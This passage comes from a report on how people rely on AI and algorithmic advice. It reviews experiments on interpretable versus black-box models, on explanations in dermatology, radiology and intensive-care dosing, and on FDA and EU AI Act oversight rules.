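The same willingness to accept advice would be harmful with a worse model. Suppose that allocators who overrule a model make the right decision 60% of the time, and that they can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. Their overall accuracy then depends on how often they accept its advice and how good it is:

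| Share of recommendations accepted | Right decisions if the model is right 80% of the time | Right decisions if the model is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 51% |
| 60% | 72% | 54% |

These figures are invented, but they show why an increase in acceptance isn't good or bad in itself. Frequent overrides lower the result by six percentage points with the better model and raise it by three with the worse one. Staff who accept a model because they can't challenge its output will probably go on accepting it if it gets worse, unless the people who vouched for it keep testing it.

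### Clear and black-box models with the same predictions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, isolated the effect of opacity more cleanly. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers predicted the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models were linear regressions, which multiply each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and add up the results.

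In the first experiment, 998 of the 1,250 participants had a model and the rest had none. The researchers varied two things about the model:

- whether it used two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight
- whether participants could see its weights (a "clear" model) or not (a "black box")

All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two-fact and eight-fact models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers chose ordinary test apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction. No colleague vouched for any of the models.

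Participants practised on ten apartments and saw the real prices. In the test, they guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the clear two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-fact black box. They reported slightly more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no visible effect on their estimates. Stated trust did not match reliance here, as was also the case for the intensive care doctors who used an AI's suggested doses.

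On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, but most should have followed it more closely, whichever version they had. On average, they would have done even better by accepting its predictions.

### A mistake that was easier to miss

The models mispriced the last two apartments in the test. Both versions added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One of these apartments, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its predicted price was $700,000 higher than that of an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom, although few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms.

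People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with a black box, though they might have been expected to notice it was too high. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a clear model estimated its price less accurately than people with a black box, and people with no model were the most accurate.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to resemble typical American house prices. As in the first, a clear model made people no more likely to follow ordinary predictions and less likely to correct the prediction for the three-bathroom apartment.

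Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload: people busy with the model's weights overlook what is odd about the apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a note that pointed out unusual apartments. With the note, the difference between clear and black-box models almost disappeared. Without it, people with clear models again corrected the mistake less than people with black-box models did.

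Overload may also explain why the clear eight-fact model had the worst results on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. People found it hard to predict, followed it less closely and made less accurate estimates. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it is less certain than the results of their planned tests.

The order of work may also matter. In the third experiment, 999 people estimated every price before they knew they would get any help. The weight of advice was about the same for the clear two-fact model and the eight-fact black box, but people with clear models corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. They may have noticed the strange mix of rooms while making their own estimates. This explanation is tentative because it rests on comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice.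 It fits Pesapane's advice that radiologists should read an image before they open the AI's output.

These results suggest a risk for the triage card. A nurse can remove a deaf patient's point for confusion only if she notices that he is deaf, and reading the reasons could distract her from noticing. But the card has only three items, and nurses know far more about patients than most online workers know about apartments, so the risk may be smaller for the card.

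### Thinking that human decisions are clear

If people dislike opacity, they should also be wary of human experts, because nobody can inspect an expert's reasoning directly. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people overlook this. Their studies found that people think they understand human decisions better than they do (described in Young, 2022, *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, British Psychological Society).

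Online participants considered one of three decisions: whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed disease, or whom to hire based on video interviews. Some read that a human expert would decide, and others that an algorithm would. In all three cases, people said they understood the human's process better.

Another group first had to explain how the person or algorithm would reach the decision, which tends to make people more realistic about what they know. Ratings of understanding fell for both, but more for the human expert, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

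Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine an expert reasons as they would themselves. Two further experiments support this:

- Telling people that even non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk increased their sense of understanding the expert but not the algorithm.
- Asking people to think about how they differed from a radiologist reduced their sense of understanding the radiologist. The same exercise with an algorithm had no such effect.

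This could explain why participants in the loan experiment by Mok and colleagues said they understood a credit analyst's predictions better than a model's, although neither came with reasons. They may have assumed that the analyst thought as they did.

A feeling of understanding seems to make people more willing to accept human experts, but at Tapestry it made allocators less willing to accept the simple model. This may be because someone who assumes that a radiologist reasons as she would has little reason to look for a mistake, whereas an allocator who can see three weeks of sales has something specific to dispute. The illusion of understanding other people might also help explain why peers' approval worked, if allocators assumed that their colleagues had judged the model as they would have, but nobody has tested this.

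Young offers another reason to trust experts who don't explain themselves. Becoming a judge takes years of competition, so a judge's career is some evidence of good decisions, and a proven record could be similar evidence for an algorithm. The experiments she describes measured people's sense of understanding, not whether they followed advice.

### When opacity raises reliance and when it lowers it

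Opacity seems most likely to increase staff's reliance on a model when its recommendation conflicts with their beliefs, they feel uncertain, and people they respect have vouched for the model. Staff can then find something to dispute in an open model, but have only their colleagues' approval to go on when the model is opaque. All three conditions were present at Tapestry, so it is unclear whether any one would be enough.

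Explaining a model could have the opposite effect if its reasoning matches what staff believe. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) hypothesises this about counsellors at a public employment agency who see an algorithm's estimate of a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. A counsellor who thinks age is the main obstacle might feel more confident in a score when the explanation mentions age, whether or not the score is right.

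Opacity may lower reliance when people have no one to vouch for the model and have a familiar alternative. Danish physicians who complained that they couldn't see how an AI worked were less likely to use it, and they could fall back on their own judgement and years of experience with the dipstick. Opacity may hardly matter when people can check a model against real outcomes, as the apartment participants did in practice. In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), described in the *Management Science* overview, a hiring algorithm's transparency also had surprisingly little effect on how 744 workers and 754 managers felt about using it.

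Leaving a model unexplained also has a drawback when staff have information it lacks. According to the same overview, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people predicting demand tended to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they had useful information that it lacked. They therefore followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced both errors. An allocator who knows that a model doesn't account for holidays can correct it before a holiday and otherwise leave it alone.

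If the problem with open models is overconfidence, managers could address it without hiding how the models work. In the hiring experiment, the share of managers who delegated to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they learned how well they had chosen candidates themselves. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied a similar problem at the fashion retailer Zara, where managers often departed from the clearance prices a system recommended. The pricing model did not change, but according to IESE Business School, clearer feedback on their actual revenue made managers follow the system more, especially those who had overridden it the most.

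A hospital could similarly show nurses what happened to patients whose triage scores they had overridden. This would be harder than counting sales, because a nurse who moves a patient up the queue never sees what would have happened if the patient had waited.

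## Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations don't reliably stop people from following an AI's wrong medical advice. In dermatology experiments, written explanations made lay people more likely to accept an AI's diagnosis whether it was right or wrong, and didn't clearly make physicians more accurate. Radiologists made more correct diagnoses when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning instead of a short answer, but they accepted its wrong diagnoses about as often. American and European law still rely partly on professionals to catch mistakes, provided they can see the basis for the advice or know about automation bias.

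### Four ways to explain a skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two online experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training read a short guide to telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole, and then each classified 12 photographs as one or the other. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

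The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the advice:

- the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it, with no explanation
- a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the diagnosis
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a few written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

Overall, AI advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended on whether the advice was right:

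| Version | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons made both the gain from correct advice and the loss from incorrect advice about one and a half times as large as with no explanation. They seem to have increased the AI's influence without helping people tell right advice from wrong. The error rate above which an aid does more harm than good was nearly the same, at 39% with written reasons and 37% with no explanation. People gained most overall from written reasons because this AI was right five times out of six.

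A separate model made the diagnoses, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V to give reasons for whatever diagnosis it received. GPT-4V could therefore supply fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. Xu and colleagues accept that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

Lay people also seem to have been poor judges of the explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article by Zewe, reports that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint supports a narrower claim. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right, the advantage of written reasons over heatmaps and similar photographs was most noticeable among explanations with low ratings. So poor text persuaded people more than a poor heatmap did, but this doesn't show that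 poor text persuaded them more than good text.

### Physicians and the bare prediction

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no patient history, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and with its help their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points.

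The physicians gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the written reasons (17.7 points). The 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 20.7), although Zewe describes the physicians as performing best with no explanation. With written reasons, the physicians had a better idea of when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

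Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever version they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected them. This is plausible, but accuracy was a poor measure of harm here. If the physicians would have been right about 11.5% of these images unaided, wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. Accuracy also would not change if a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI.

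A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat better evidence. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than the physicians. But Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Each physician saw two or three images with wrong advice. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of these would get them all wrong about three-quarters of the time, and could then count as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects lack of knowledge, and students presumably knew less than physicians.

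### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a clearer benefit from explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

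Radiologists shown the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the short answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists shown the short answer or the list weren't clearly more accurate than those working without AI.

Part of the 7.2-point gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer. If radiologists accepted about 90% of right diagnoses, the extra correct advice could account for up to 4.5 points of the gain, or less if some radiologists would have solved those cases anyway. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. It was no longer statistically significant when they included only cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, though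 this excluded many cases where the format could have mattered.

The short answer also often gave a few findings along with the prediction. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of brief and full explanations than of opacity and openness.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. An explanation that does this should widen the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice:

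selectivity = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

The study reports how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or its first choice when it gave a list:

| Output | Diagnosis and explanation both right | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 30.6% | 59.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% | 60.4 points |
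| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% | 7.7 points |

Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more selective than the list did, but no more selective than the short answer did. They also accepted 94% of correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, so they may have judged the diagnosis directly and paid little attention to the steps. These figures are rough, because GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes in each format, and not always on the same cases.

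The list's poor result is surprising, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues think five named options can look like a complete set, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

### Differences between the tasks

The physicians' results conflict less than they first appear to, because a small benefit of up to about four points would fit both. In dermatology, the interval for written reasons compared with a bare prediction runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. In radiology, the interval for full reasoning compared with a short answer runs from a gain of 0.3 points to a gain of 14.2.

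If the difference is real, expertise may explain part of it. The radiologists worked in their own specialty, whereas the primary care physicians were diagnosing skin diseases that they rarely identified correctly. Dermatologists have also gained from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with AI advice alone, although 20 did worse with explanations.

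The radiologists could also check GPT-4's reasoning against the description of symptoms and history that came with each case, while the primary care physicians had only a photograph.

How the researchers produced the explanations could also matter. In the radiology study, GPT-4 made its own diagnosis, and asking it to reason step by step may have improved that diagnosis. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V explained a diagnosis that another model had already made, so its explanation couldn't improve the diagnosis. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

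### Persuading a reader and letting her check

Some explanations make an answer more convincing without helping the reader find out whether it is right. In one of Xu's cases, the AI mistook an irregular but non-cancerous mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's reasons included, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A lay person can confirm this from the photograph but may not know that non-cancerous moles of this kind can also be lopsided. Checking the statement then only makes her more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

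In one of Spitzer's cases, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and masses in her liver. GPT-4 correctly concluded that a melanoma had started in the eye and spread. It took the long blindness as a sign of an old tumour and the liver masses as a sign that it had spread. A radiologist can check this reasoning against the record, the scans and their own knowledge of where this cancer spreads.

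A radiologist can also spot a step in GPT-4's explanation that adds nothing. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", GPT-4 cited the surgical removal of a patient's eye, although the description gave no laboratory result. By contrast, the list of diagnoses for the same patient wrongly put cancer that had spread from elsewhere in the body first and didn't mention her blindness, so a radiologist would have had to notice the omission herself.

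Someone's ability to check an explanation therefore depends on their knowledge as well as the text. A dermatologist might recognise that a lopsided shape alone isn't enough for a diagnosis. Even people who can follow the reasoning may reject good advice, as the fashion retailer's staff often did.

Trust is a poor guide to whether an explanation has made a system's advice easier to check. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but an explanation that merely persuaded them would also have increased both.

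### Unsafe doses in intensive care

In the sepsis study by Nagendran and colleagues, the explanation showed which patient measurements had most influenced the AI's suggested dose. The suggestion shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 85 millilitres an hour with this explanation and 90 without it. Several doctors said the listed measurements made little sense physiologically. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the advice.

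That study couldn't test over-reliance because nobody knew the right doses. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, came closer by recommending some doses that most specialists would consider dangerous. They put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients, choosing doses before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, and each came with four kinds of explanation.

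The researchers asked whether the physicians would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The physicians said they would stop 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. The figure for unsafe doses rises to 92% if it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have prevented the mistake. The nurse then tried to persuade each physician to accept one of the unsafe recommendations, and succeeded with two of the 38, both junior.

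These physicians resisted wrong advice much better than most of the people in the mammogram and prescribing experiments. But the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was short of time, and the researchers had said that the AI was untested on new patients. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations helped.

Eye-tracking suggests that explanations may not have done much to reduce over-reliance. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed data from the 19 physicians for whom the tracking worked. These physicians fixated on the AI's screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the additional fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75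 in safe ones, a difference that the study was too small to confirm.

Festor and colleagues add that the physicians didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. Perhaps they recognised an absurd dose immediately and had no need to investigate. They might have consulted the explanations if the error had been subtler, but the study didn't include such an error.

### Deciding before seeing the AI

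An alternative to explaining the AI's advice is to change when people see it. Xu and colleagues had some participants diagnose each image, then see the AI's advice and revise their answer. The others saw the advice first, then reconsidered with it hidden.

More people were deferential when the AI came first. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which could be due to chance. It was largest, at 19 points, among physicians who were given written reasons. But the 153 physicians were split among eight groups, so 19 points represents only three or four people, and the measure of deference has the problem described above. Final accuracy didn't clearly depend on the order in either experiment.

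Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. Zewe describes a version in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved diagnoses when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards.

Both could be right, because forming an opinion first may protect people from bad advice and also make them slower to accept good advice. The intensive care physicians, who all chose a dose first, stopped most of the unsafe recommendations but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. So deciding first is most useful when the software is often wrong or its mistakes are especially dangerous.

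A triage nurse could record her own estimate of a patient's urgency before the screen shows the score. This would take extra time with every patient, but it would also let the hospital measure how much the score changes her decisions.

### The FDA's test of independent review

American law uses explanations to help decide which software needs regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) distinguishes "device" software, which the FDA regulates, from "non-device" software, which it doesn't.

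Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support health professionals rather than patients. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

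The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 guidance, and reissued it on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients and required data, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant information about the particular patient, including what is unknown, according to an article in the National Law Review.

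Urgency matters too, because clinicians need time to review advice. Another article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA has removed most of the language that automatically denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions. The agency now considers urgency and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can review the advice. A nurse could easily check software for the three-point triage rule by counting the points herself, but its use in an emergency department could make it less likely to qualify for the exemption.

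The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not what they do with it. There is some evidence that experts can reject bad advice, particularly when the error is gross, but less evidence that seeing the basis for the advice is what enables them to. A general description of how the software was validated may also be of little use for a particular patient. The Danish physicians who knew an AI's exact accuracy still gave its negative results too little weight.

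The dermatology and radiology studies are only indirectly relevant to the test, because software that analyses images can't qualify for the exemption. But limiting the exemption to software for professionals is consistent with Xu's results, in which written reasons misled lay people most.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

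Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the three-point triage rule would probably fall outside it even if it were presented on a screen.

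Knowing about automation bias seems to do little by itself to prevent it. The medical students in Lyell's prescribing simulation knew that alerts were sometimes wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan had learned to check a language model's output, yet both groups did worse when the advice was wrong. The later trial of accuracy reminders had a better result, but it combined the reminder with a warning light for each case.

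The power to override advice is more clearly useful than an explanation, because a clinician who spots an error can't act on it without that power. UK surgeons can refuse a liver for a patient but can't move another patient up the ranking, however well they understand the score.

Neither the FDA's criterion nor Article 14 specifically requires a developer to show that an explanation makes users more selective about the advice they accept. A developer could test this by giving professionals the same mix of right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation, and comparing how often they accept each. The test should include subtle errors as well as absurd ones. It should also include cases that the professionals usually get right on their own, because otherwise their accuracy may already be too low for wrong advice to reduce it much, as with the primary care physicians.
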